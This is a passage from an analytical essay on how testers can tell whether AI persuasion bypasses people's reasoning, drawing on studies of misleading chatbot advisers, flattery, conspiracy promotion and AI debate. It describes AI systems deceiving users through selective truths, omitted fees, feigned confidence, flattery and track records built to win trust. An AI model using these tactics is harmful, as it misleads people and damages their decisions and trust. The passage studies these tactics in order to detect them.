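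Byrnes's argument is harder to answer when an AI changes what people care about. If a chatbot persuades a borrower to stop minding unpredictable payments, there is no fact to vary, such as the size of the fee. One commenter suggested asking whether people regard the way their views changed as legitimate. Many people refuse heroin although they know they would want more of it afterwards, because they don't trust that way of acquiring a desire. Byrnes found this helpful for thinking about the problem but didn't consider it a definition.

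### Treating bypassing as a matter of degree

One reply to the heuristics objection is that influence can bypass reasoning to different degrees, and only the worst cases matter. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2023) argues that the ethical objections become very forceful as manipulators' motives become more selfish and their ability to bypass people's capacity to deliberate improves. Several of the tests already measure degree. For example, the invented chatbots Wren and Finch had argument-strength gaps of 10 and 2 points.

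This reply helps with mixed cases, such as a sound cost comparison in a flattering tone. It doesn't help with the friend in the bank, whose advice worked entirely through a shortcut and would therefore be at the extreme end of the scale. A con artist who posed as a bank employee could get the same score, because the scale measures how much people relied on a shortcut, not whether the person they trusted deserved that trust.

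### When a sign stops tracking the truth

A better reply is that a shortcut is legitimate as long as the sign it relies on is reliable, and that a manipulator exploits the shortcut by making the sign unreliable. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that many heuristics are good rules to reason with, and that people can set them aside when they see a better way. He also warns that the designer of a choice can rely on people to guide themselves to the designer's ends. The con artist relies in this way on people following the rule that bank employees know about loans.

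Testers can measure whether a sign of a correct answer is reliable. For example, they can test the rule that confident answers are right. Suppose borrowers have to say which of two loans will cost less. They know nothing about either, so without advice they have a 50 per cent chance of being right. The testers check a human adviser's answers and find that 80 per cent of her confident answers are right, compared with 60 per cent of her hesitant ones.

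Developers have trained an AI to sound equally confident in every answer, and half its answers are right. The testers reword some of these answers to sound hesitant, which doesn't affect how often they are right. Each borrower then sees one answer, without reasons, and estimates how likely it is to be correct. All the numbers are invented.

| | Human adviser | AI trained to sound confident |
|---|---|---|
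| Confident answers that are right | 80% | 50% |
| Hesitant answers that are right | 60% | 50% |
| Warranted reliance on confidence | 20 points | 0 points |
| Borrowers' belief in a confident answer | 74% | 72% |
| Borrowers' belief in a hesitant answer | 58% | 57% |
| Actual reliance on confidence | 16 points | 15 points |

An experiment that varied only the tone would show nearly the same effect for both, 16 points for the adviser and 15 for the AI. A tester who treated any effect of tone as bypassed reasoning would flag the adviser along with the AI. Testers who also know how often the answers are right can tell the two apart, because borrowers rely on the adviser's confidence slightly less than they should, while all 15 points of their reliance on the AI's confidence are unwarranted.

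Suppose borrowers who compared the loans themselves would choose correctly 70 per cent of the time, and a wrong choice costs €260. If they follow the AI's confident answers instead, 20 more in every hundred choose wrongly, which costs an average of €52 per borrower.

The borrowers may still have reasoned well. Someone who can't tell which kind of speaker they're dealing with has to go by how often confident answers are right in general. If nine in ten of the confident answers they get come from people like the adviser and one in ten from AIs like this one, 77 per cent will be right, so believing the AI at 72 per cent is reasonable. If half come from such AIs, the figure falls to 65 per cent. This also harms the honest adviser, because people who can't tell her apart from the AIs should trust her confident answers less than her record deserves.

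To see whether borrowers can give up the shortcut, the testers next tell some of them that this AI's confident answers are right only half the time, and check that they have understood. If their reliance on confidence falls from 15 points to about zero, they were using a rule they could revise, and the AI was taking advantage of what they didn't know. If it stays at 15, the confident tone influences them regardless of how reliable they believe it is. That influence would bypass reasoning even by the standards of people who defend shortcuts, because the borrowers themselves no longer have a rule that justifies it.

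Real signs of reliability vary in how well they work. In the explanations that Steyvers and colleagues studied, length did not indicate accuracy. When Hackenburg and colleagues told an AI to use more facts, a large number of facts became a worse sign of reliability.

The measurement has limits. Testers need questions with known answers, and a sign that works for loans may not work for tax or medicine. Signs also occur together, so if the adviser speaks faster when she is confident, testers who change only her words will miss part of what her listeners rely on.

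### Comparing an AI with ordinary human advice

Another reply is to drop the ideal of careful reasoning and ask whether an AI bypasses people's reasoning more than ordinary human advisers do. Political theorists Keith Dowding and Alexandra Oprea take a similar approach to public policy in *Manipulation in politics and public policy* (2024), where they argue that a manipulative nudge can be acceptable if it replaces something more manipulative. For example, a government that reserved eye-level shelves for healthy food would replace the usual practice of giving them to the companies that pay most.

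A tester could have human advisers argue for loan A under the same conditions as Finch. If the gap between their strong and weak reasons is only 3 points, Finch's gap of 2 looks normal. This comparison would avoid holding a developer to a standard that no human could meet. But the result depends on which humans the tester recruits. A chatbot may compare well with commission-paid salespeople and badly with debt counsellors, and there is no obvious reason to prefer either group as the standard.

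Comparing single conversations also misses the effect of everyone consulting the same adviser. Asking several people is a good shortcut as long as they make their mistakes independently. If three friends are each right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 78 per cent of the time. If all three got their opinion from the same chatbot, which is also right 70 per cent of the time, asking all three is no better than asking one. The chatbot may therefore make the shortcut less useful even if it is no more manipulative than any of the friends.

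### Asking whether people would endorse the influence

One reply is that people might approve of an influence after learning exactly how it worked. A borrower would probably be content to learn that they took loan A because their friend works in a bank, but not that they took it because a chatbot made up a deadline. This reply allows for shortcuts, since people can endorse the ones they use.

The philosopher John Doris holds that people aren't acting as rational agents when they wouldn't recognize the real cause of their behaviour as a reason for it. Levy objects that people can be wrong about what counts as a reason. Dowding and Oprea describe an experiment in which Californian households received one of several messages about saving energy. The message that most neighbours were already saving energy reduced electricity use the most, yet people rated their neighbours' habits as the least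 important reason to save. If researchers had shown them this influence, many would presumably have rejected it as a reason, although what most neighbours manage to do is useful evidence about what is practical.

Testers should ask people whether they endorse an influence before exposing them to it, or ask other people, because, as Byrnes points out, a brainwashed person is glad afterwards to have been brainwashed. Testers should also write the description of the influence themselves, since a persuasive AI could describe its own methods in a way that wins approval. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr came closest so far to testing endorsement when they used a card to reveal the chatbot's secret instructions. However, they measured whether the influence still worked once people knew about it, and people can still be influenced by something they disapprove of.

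Dowding and Oprea avoid relying on the listener's reasoning. They accept that much behaviour is habitual and involves no conscious deliberation, and that people often believe things on hearsay or poor evidence without anyone having manipulated them. In their account, influence is free of manipulation if it meets two conditions:

- The speaker offers reasons that the speaker also finds suitable, even if other reasons outweigh them in the speaker's own case.
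- The speaker means to give true and relevant information and doesn't hide anything that bears on their intentions.

The friend in the bank meets both conditions. James, whose arguments led his cousin Jacques to suicide, fails the first because he didn't think the absence of God was a reason to die. Someone who sincerely passes on a false rumour doesn't manipulate anyone, though whoever started it may have manipulated everyone who heard it.

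They classify an influence that offers no visible reasons, such as the order of food in a cafeteria, as manipulative to some degree. To judge how manipulative it is, they imagine the speaker honestly explaining it. A café could comfortably tell customers that it puts salads at eye level to encourage healthy eating, but a supermarket would be more embarrassed to say that it sells shelf space to the highest bidder.

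Both conditions concern what the speaker thinks and intends, which makes them awkward to apply to an AI. Testers can ask the company that built the AI to write the explanation, and can test whether the AI would still give a reason when the reason was bad. But the company may not know the explanation, because a model rewarded for changing people's minds may learn to sound confident without anyone having decided that it should.

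### What is left of the bypass test

If the objection is right, testers can't conclude that an AI bypassed people's reasoning just because those people used a shortcut. A small argument-strength gap, an effect that survives without facts, or a strong response to a label would each show only that people were relying on something other than the arguments. These results would still help testers decide which sign to check. Suppose Finch persuades people almost as well with weak reasons as with strong ones, and its effect disappears when a plain, hesitant text presents the same reasons. The testers should then find out how often Finch is right when it sounds sure.

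Checking signs against the truth can also catch a case that the earlier tests missed. The chatbot selling loan B truthfully said that its monthly payments were lower but left out the fee. The borrower used a sensible rule, that the loan with lower monthly payments is usually cheaper. Suppose this holds for 90 per cent of the pairs of loans on the market, but for only 40 per cent of the pairs for which the chatbot brings up monthly payments. The chatbot would then be mentioning lower payments mostly when they are misleading. A tester could find this out from a few hundred conversations, without investigating how any borrower reasoned.

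## Testing when people cannot judge the AI's arguments

Suppose a chatbot recommends the variable-rate loan D over loan C because of a statistical model of future interest rates. Testers write two versions of its argument, one with a sound model and one with an error in a single equation. An economist would find the error in an hour. The borrower reads carefully but can't tell whether the model is sound, and moves 10 points towards D either way.

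The argument-strength gap is zero because the borrower doesn't know enough to tell the two versions apart, even though the chatbot hasn't bypassed anyone's reasoning. A bonus for choosing the cheaper loan might help an inattentive borrower, but it wouldn't help this one. The other listener tests have the same problem, because someone who doesn't understand the model can't tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones and can only guess how much the evidence should count. People can therefore reason as well as their knowledge allows and still fail every test of sensitivity to argument strength. This ability gap already exists between doctors and patients, and it would also exist between doctors and an AI that knows more than they do.

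### Who can label the arguments

Someone has to decide which arguments are strong before testers can compare them. An economist can do this for the interest-rate model. The more an AI knows, the fewer people can check its arguments, and even experts may start to mistake sound but subtle arguments for bad ones.

Labelling errors make people look less sensitive to reasons than they are. If experts put a share *e* of each set's arguments in the wrong set, then:

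measured gap = (1 − 2*e*) × true gap

If the true gap were 10 points, the testers would measure a gap of 8 points with 10 per cent of the labels wrong and 4 points with 30 per cent wrong. If the experts were guessing, *e* would be one half and the measured gap would be zero, however well the listeners reasoned.

Testers can avoid some of this by taking an argument they know is correct and introducing an error at one step, so they know which version is worse. Someone must still have established that the original argument is sound, and the errors testers think of may not resemble those an AI would use to mislead people.

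Letting the audience grade the arguments would be worse. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), nearly 4,000 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued for or against it. An AI fact-checker with web search classed 91 per cent of the theories as false. Yet in the first experiment, people rated the strength of the arguments for the theories at 4.1 out of 5 on average, and the arguments against them at 3.8. The pattern was the same in the second experiment.

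### Questions with known answers

When people cannot judge an AI's arguments, the main alternative is to grade its conclusions. Testers need only the correct answers to measure the truth advantage, which is how much more often a persuader succeeds when arguing for a true answer than for a false one. True answers usually have better support, so people who respond to the quality of reasons should be easier to persuade of them.

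In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (November 2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues report four experiments using 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. For example, participants had to say whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool (it falls). They answered all 30 questions, rated their confidence, and then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer.

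The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. In the main comparison, it was either right in all four or wrong in all four. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. In the third experiment, which had 420 students, the fifth question was one the participant had answered correctly with high confidence (95 per cent on average), so the adviser always argued for a false answer. Some students saw only a one-line hint giving the AI's answer. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer.

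| Adviser's record | Conversation, feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, feedback | Hint, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

With feedback, people relied much more on the adviser that had been right. Without feedback, the adviser that had always been wrong persuaded 48 per cent and the one that had always been right persuaded 38 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The first two experiments gave similar results on questions that people were unsure about. Without feedback, advisers with good records persuaded 90 per cent and those with bad records persuaded 89 per cent. With feedback, the figures were 95 and 61 per cent.

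Many of the 67 per cent who abandoned a correct answer may have reasoned well. Someone who started with no idea of the adviser's accuracy, then saw it get four answers out of four right, should expect it to be right about five times in six. Its disagreement is therefore five times as likely if their own answer is wrong as if it is right. A student who really had a 95 per cent chance of being right should still have been about 79 per cent sure after the adviser disagreed. However, 45 per cent of the answers people gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong. At that error rate, the student's chance of being right after the disagreement was about 20 per cent, so switching was sensible.

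By the same calculation, the 61 per cent seem to have chosen badly. They followed the adviser after seeing it give four wrong answers in a row. When there are only two options and an adviser is usually wrong, its advice is a good reason to choose the other option.

### When the truth helps

Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which the AI disagreed with the participant and its track record couldn't affect the comparison. The AI succeeded 81 per cent of the time when arguing for true answers and 71 per cent when arguing for false ones. The advantage of arguing for the truth was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50 per cent confident in their answer beforehand and about 17 points for people who were 90 per cent confident. People who knew little were about equally easy to move in either direction, as the ability gap would predict.

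Part of the advantage may come from the AI's behaviour rather than the listeners' judgment. Models sometimes abandoned a false answer midway but almost never abandoned a true one. Excluding the 12 conversations in which a model abandoned its answer reduced the advantage to just below statistical significance. This correction is strict, because some of those participants may have made the AI give up by arguing well. The true answer was also usually the one the model would have given if asked neutrally, so the model may argue better for answers its training favours.

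Conversation seemed to help people tell true answers from false ones. In the early conversations of the third experiment, among people without feedback, the AI won 81 per cent of its disagreements when it was right and 48 per cent when it was wrong. One-line hints did no better when they were right (25 per cent) than when they were wrong (32 per cent). If this pattern is real, people were using something in what the AI said. But each person received only true advice or only false advice during those trials, and in the first conversation the advantage of true advice over false was too small to detect.

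The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. People arguing for an assigned answer succeeded 65 per cent of the time when it was true and 33 per cent when it was false. GPT-5 succeeded 78 per cent of the time when the answer was true and 63 per cent when it was false. The smaller gap for GPT-5 would make sense if better persuaders can argue well for any answer, true or false, but the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant.

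Jones and colleagues also had a model label the tactics in each conversation. Flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with success. When the AI's opening message flattered the participant, the odds of persuading them were about 2.5 times higher, even after adjusting for how the participant had opened. Flattery has nothing to do with whether a rock raises the water level, so a causal effect would be good evidence of bypassed reasoning. But the researchers didn't assign flattery at random, and models may flatter people who already seem ready to agree. Flattery also can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 still persuaded most people while flattering them in only 8 per cent of comparable conversations, compared with 40 per cent for the older GPT-4.5.

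### Scoring a truth advantage

The size of a truth advantage depends heavily on how testers calculate it. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz while a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person, argued for a right or wrong answer to each question. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for convincing them. People gave the answer Claude argued for 88.6 per cent of the time when it was true and 45.7 per cent when it was false. For human persuaders, the figures were 85.1 and 35.4 per cent.

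Quiz accuracy gives a fairer comparison than truth advantage, the difference between how often people agree with a persuader when it favours the true answer and when it favours the false one. Claude's truth advantage was 43 points, but a silent persuader's would have been about 40. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 per cent of the answers right, so they would have "agreed" with a silent persuader about 70 per cent of the time when it favoured the true answer and 30 per cent when it favoured the false one.

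| Persuader | Accuracy when arguing for true answers | Accuracy when arguing for false answers | Change in odds of a right answer, true / false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% | – |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% | × 1.5 / ÷ 1.4 |
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% | × 2.0 / ÷ 1.9 |

Claude lowered people's accuracy by 15.1 percentage points with false answers and raised it by slightly less, 12.2 points, with true ones. But it corrected 41 per cent of wrong answers and spoiled only 22 per cent of right ones. True answers doubled people's odds of being right, and false answers almost halved them, so on the odds scale, which Bayes' rule uses, true answers had hardly any advantage. Odds are the best of the three measures because they adjust for how many people were right to begin with. The calculation is approximate, because the accuracy figures for true answers should match the agreement rates but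 are 6 or 7 points lower.

Quiz takers became warier. Claude's success with false answers fell by about 1.6 points with each question, while its success with true answers didn't detectably decline. In the no-feedback experiments by Jones and colleagues, trust in the AI didn't fall in this way. One possible reason is that the quiz takers knew more. They got 70 per cent right on their own, compared with about half in the other study, so they had more chances to catch the AI in an error.

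### Raising and lowering conspiracy beliefs

The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues both raised and lowered the same sort of belief. Participants' belief started at an average of about 55 out of 100. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, the second used the ordinary version, and the third used the ordinary version with instructions to make only accurate arguments.

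| Version of GPT-4o | Rise when arguing for the theory | Fall when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Ordinary | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Told to be accurate | 4.6 points | 11.0 points |

The difference between arguing for and against a theory was not statistically significant in either of the first two experiments. Large changes in belief, however, were more often toward the truth. With safeguards removed, 16 per cent of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against a theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for one.

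Telling the AI to be accurate cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two thirds. Part of the reduction came from the about 15 per cent of conversations in which the AI disobeyed and argued against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64 per cent of the effect of the ordinary version. In a fourth experiment with newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all raised belief substantially when told to. GPT-5.2 mostly refused, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

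In the third experiment, the truth advantage came from what the AI was willing to say, and there is little sign that listeners had become better judges. A tester who sees a large truth advantage should find out whether it comes from the AI's restraint or the listeners' judgment. If it comes from the AI's restraint, removing that restraint will produce an AI that persuades people of falsehoods equally well. Restraint about individual claims also doesn't guarantee honest persuasion. Among the pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three experiments. The AI was choosing true statements that supported a false conclusion, as the chatbot did when it compared monthly payments and left out the fee.

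Afterwards the researchers told the misled participants that the AI had deceived them, and another AI rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered their belief by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. The participants could respond to a counterargument once they had one, although learning of the deception also gave them a reason to change their minds.

### AI against expert persuaders

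Professional persuaders are a useful comparison for AI because they can also argue for either side. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, an AI and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, argued for positions on British policy in text chats that typically lasted 14 minutes. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight paid hours to prepare and could win up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

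Researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place at any point in their old conversations. After about eight hours of this, the AI still led by 4.1 points. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, the AI raised donations from a £1 bonus by 21 pence on average, while professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

The AI's lead disappeared only when researchers limited its messages to roughly the length and speed of the coached debaters' messages, and it then did exactly as well as they did. Without those limits, an AI reply had 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. The limits also cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness,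 and the number of accurate claims for only 75 per cent.

People hardly noticed when claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. They also felt they had learned about as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. The number of claims may therefore persuade people partly as a delivery cue.

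If the AI had merely overwhelmed people with volume, the elaboration likelihood model would predict that its effect faded faster than the human persuaders'. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their views again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The AI kept at least as large a share of its effect, contrary to the prediction, though both remaining effects were too small to compare well.

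### When trusting an expert is reasonable

People who can't assess an argument may still have good reasons to accept its conclusion. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that someone can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons, without having or even understanding the expert's reasons. He pointed to a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. If each had insisted on checking everything personally, they would have had no result. On Hardwig's view, refusing to defer to an expert can therefore be irrational.

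Alvin Goldman asked in 2001 how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: how well each expert argues against the other, how many other experts agree with each, what qualified people say about each expert's competence, what interests and biases each one has, and how often each has been right. He thought track records might be the best of these. A novice who can't check an astronomer's method for predicting eclipses can still see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day.

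A persuasive AI can undermine several of these. An AI trained to win debates will argue better than its opponent whether or not it is right. Agreement among several chatbots means little if their developers trained them on much the same data, and Goldman pointed out that followers who would repeat whatever a guru says add no support to the guru's claims. Users often don't know what the operator has instructed a chatbot to promote. A track record is harder to fake, but an AI can build one on easy questions and then rely on it to be believed on a difficult one.

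Testers can still examine deference by varying the evidence about the speaker instead of the strength of the arguments. Reasonable deference should shrink as that evidence gets worse. In the experiment with the confident students, when they had feedback, the adviser with a good record persuaded 46 percentage points more of them than the adviser with a bad record. Without feedback, the adviser with the good record persuaded 10 points fewer, though that difference may be chance. Those students had almost no evidence about the adviser to respond to, so a tester who ran only the version without feedback would wrongly conclude that the AI's influence was insensitive to reasons of any kind.

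### Clarity that stops inquiry

In "The Seductions of Clarity" (2021), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a danger that Hardwig's and Goldman's accounts leave out. He argues that because people have limited time, they stop investigating when something feels clear. This is usually sensible, but someone who wants people to stop early can build a system of thought that feels clear without helping them understand. His examples include conspiracy theories, which explain everything through a single hidden plot, and simple numerical scores that replace complicated values.

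An AI that explains things fluently could produce a great deal of this kind of clarity. This is a problem for bypass tests that look for careful thought, because a borrower who understands a neat but false account of interest rates may list many thoughts about the loans and feel no pressure. They also don't feel that they are deferring, because they think they have seen for themselves why D is cheaper.

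Some results fit this description. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, people's confidence on the final question rose from 21 to 76 per cent during a conversation of about a minute, while their accuracy went from 51 to 47 per cent. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) studied people judging arguments that played on known biases. The judges who reported the highest confidence were right less than half the time, and those who said they knew the relevant bias by name resisted it no better than the others.

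A tester can measure engineered clarity by comparing how much an explanation raises people's confidence with how much it raises their accuracy. Testers can also ask people to apply what they think they understand. A borrower who understands why D is cheaper should be able to say what would happen if interest rates rose by 2 points. If the chatbot leaves people surer of its answer but no better at such questions, its explanation made them feel they understood but taught them little. This test requires follow-up questions with known answers, which may exist even when the original question has no known answer.

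### Feedback, opponents and proofs

When people can't judge an argument unaided, testers can help them and see whether the AI's influence becomes reason-responsive. If it does, people's lack of ability explains why the influence wasn't reason-responsive before. The simplest help is feedback, which lets testers measure whether people trust an AI less after it has been wrong. But feedback arrives too late for many decisions. For example, a borrower may learn only after five years which loan was cheaper. Feedback also didn't help people understand the AI's motives. After four wrong answers and full feedback, participants rated deliberate deception and honest error about equally likely, although the AI had been instructed to mislead them.

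Testers can also give the AI an opponent. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI safety via debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. A judge who couldn't find a flaw alone may recognize it once the other side points it out. Suppose a chatbot arguing alone moves borrowers 14 points towards D whether or not D is cheaper. With an equally capable AI arguing for C, it moves them 11 points when D is cheaper and 2 points when it isn't, so the truth advantage rises from zero to 9 points. The borrowers could evidently weigh the reasons when someone showed them where to look. If the opponent made no difference, the testers would have better grounds to suspect that the chatbot's manner was persuading the borrowers, although the debate might also have been too difficult to follow.

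Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with 507 people on ten little-known subjects in science and technology. Each person chose between two statements, read arguments from two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single AI argued for one of the answers and took questions, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

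These gains are modest. The judges ended up about 8 points above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Judging from the percentages, about 92 people judged a debate and 80 heard a single advocate, and the 9-point difference in their final accuracy has a margin of error of about 15 points. The debate group also happened to start with more wrong answers, which left more room for improvement. When judges answered a related question on the same subject, accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent. That change was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that the judges gained understanding they could apply to new cases. Accuracy rose more, from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, when several people's answers were combined through weighted voting.

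When AI models acted as judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent and appeared to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 79.0, though the drop could be due to chance. Testers therefore can't assume that results will carry over if they replace human judges with cheaper AI ones.

Carro and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which debate helped most when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that the gains over a single advocate were smaller on problems in mathematics, coding and logic. A hidden text gives the honest side something to quote. In a technical dispute, there may be no short passage that settles it, and a dishonest debater can build an argument so long that an honest opponent knows it contains a mistake but can't find it.

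A proof that people can check for themselves avoids some of this. Finding the two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes effort, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. In mathematics, an AI can write its proof in a formal language, and a small program then checks every step. The reader doesn't need to understand the proof or trust the AI, but does have to trust the checking program. Other people can examine that program, and it wasn't built to persuade the reader.

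Checkable proofs would allow the cleanest version of the bypass test. Testers could give some borrowers a valid calculation of the loans' costs and others one with an error, along with a tool that reports whether the calculation is correct. Any change in belief after the tool rejects the calculation must come from something else. If the AI's argument shifts borrowers' beliefs by 12 points when the tool accepts the calculation and by 9 when the tool rejects it, most of the change has little to do with the calculation.

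Proofs cannot cover every claim that matters. A chatbot could prove that loan D will cost less if interest rates follow a certain path, and the checker would confirm it. But nobody can prove that rates will follow that path, because that is a forecast. The chatbot could then use its correct calculation to make the forecast seem more credible, even though it is the one assumption the borrower cannot check.
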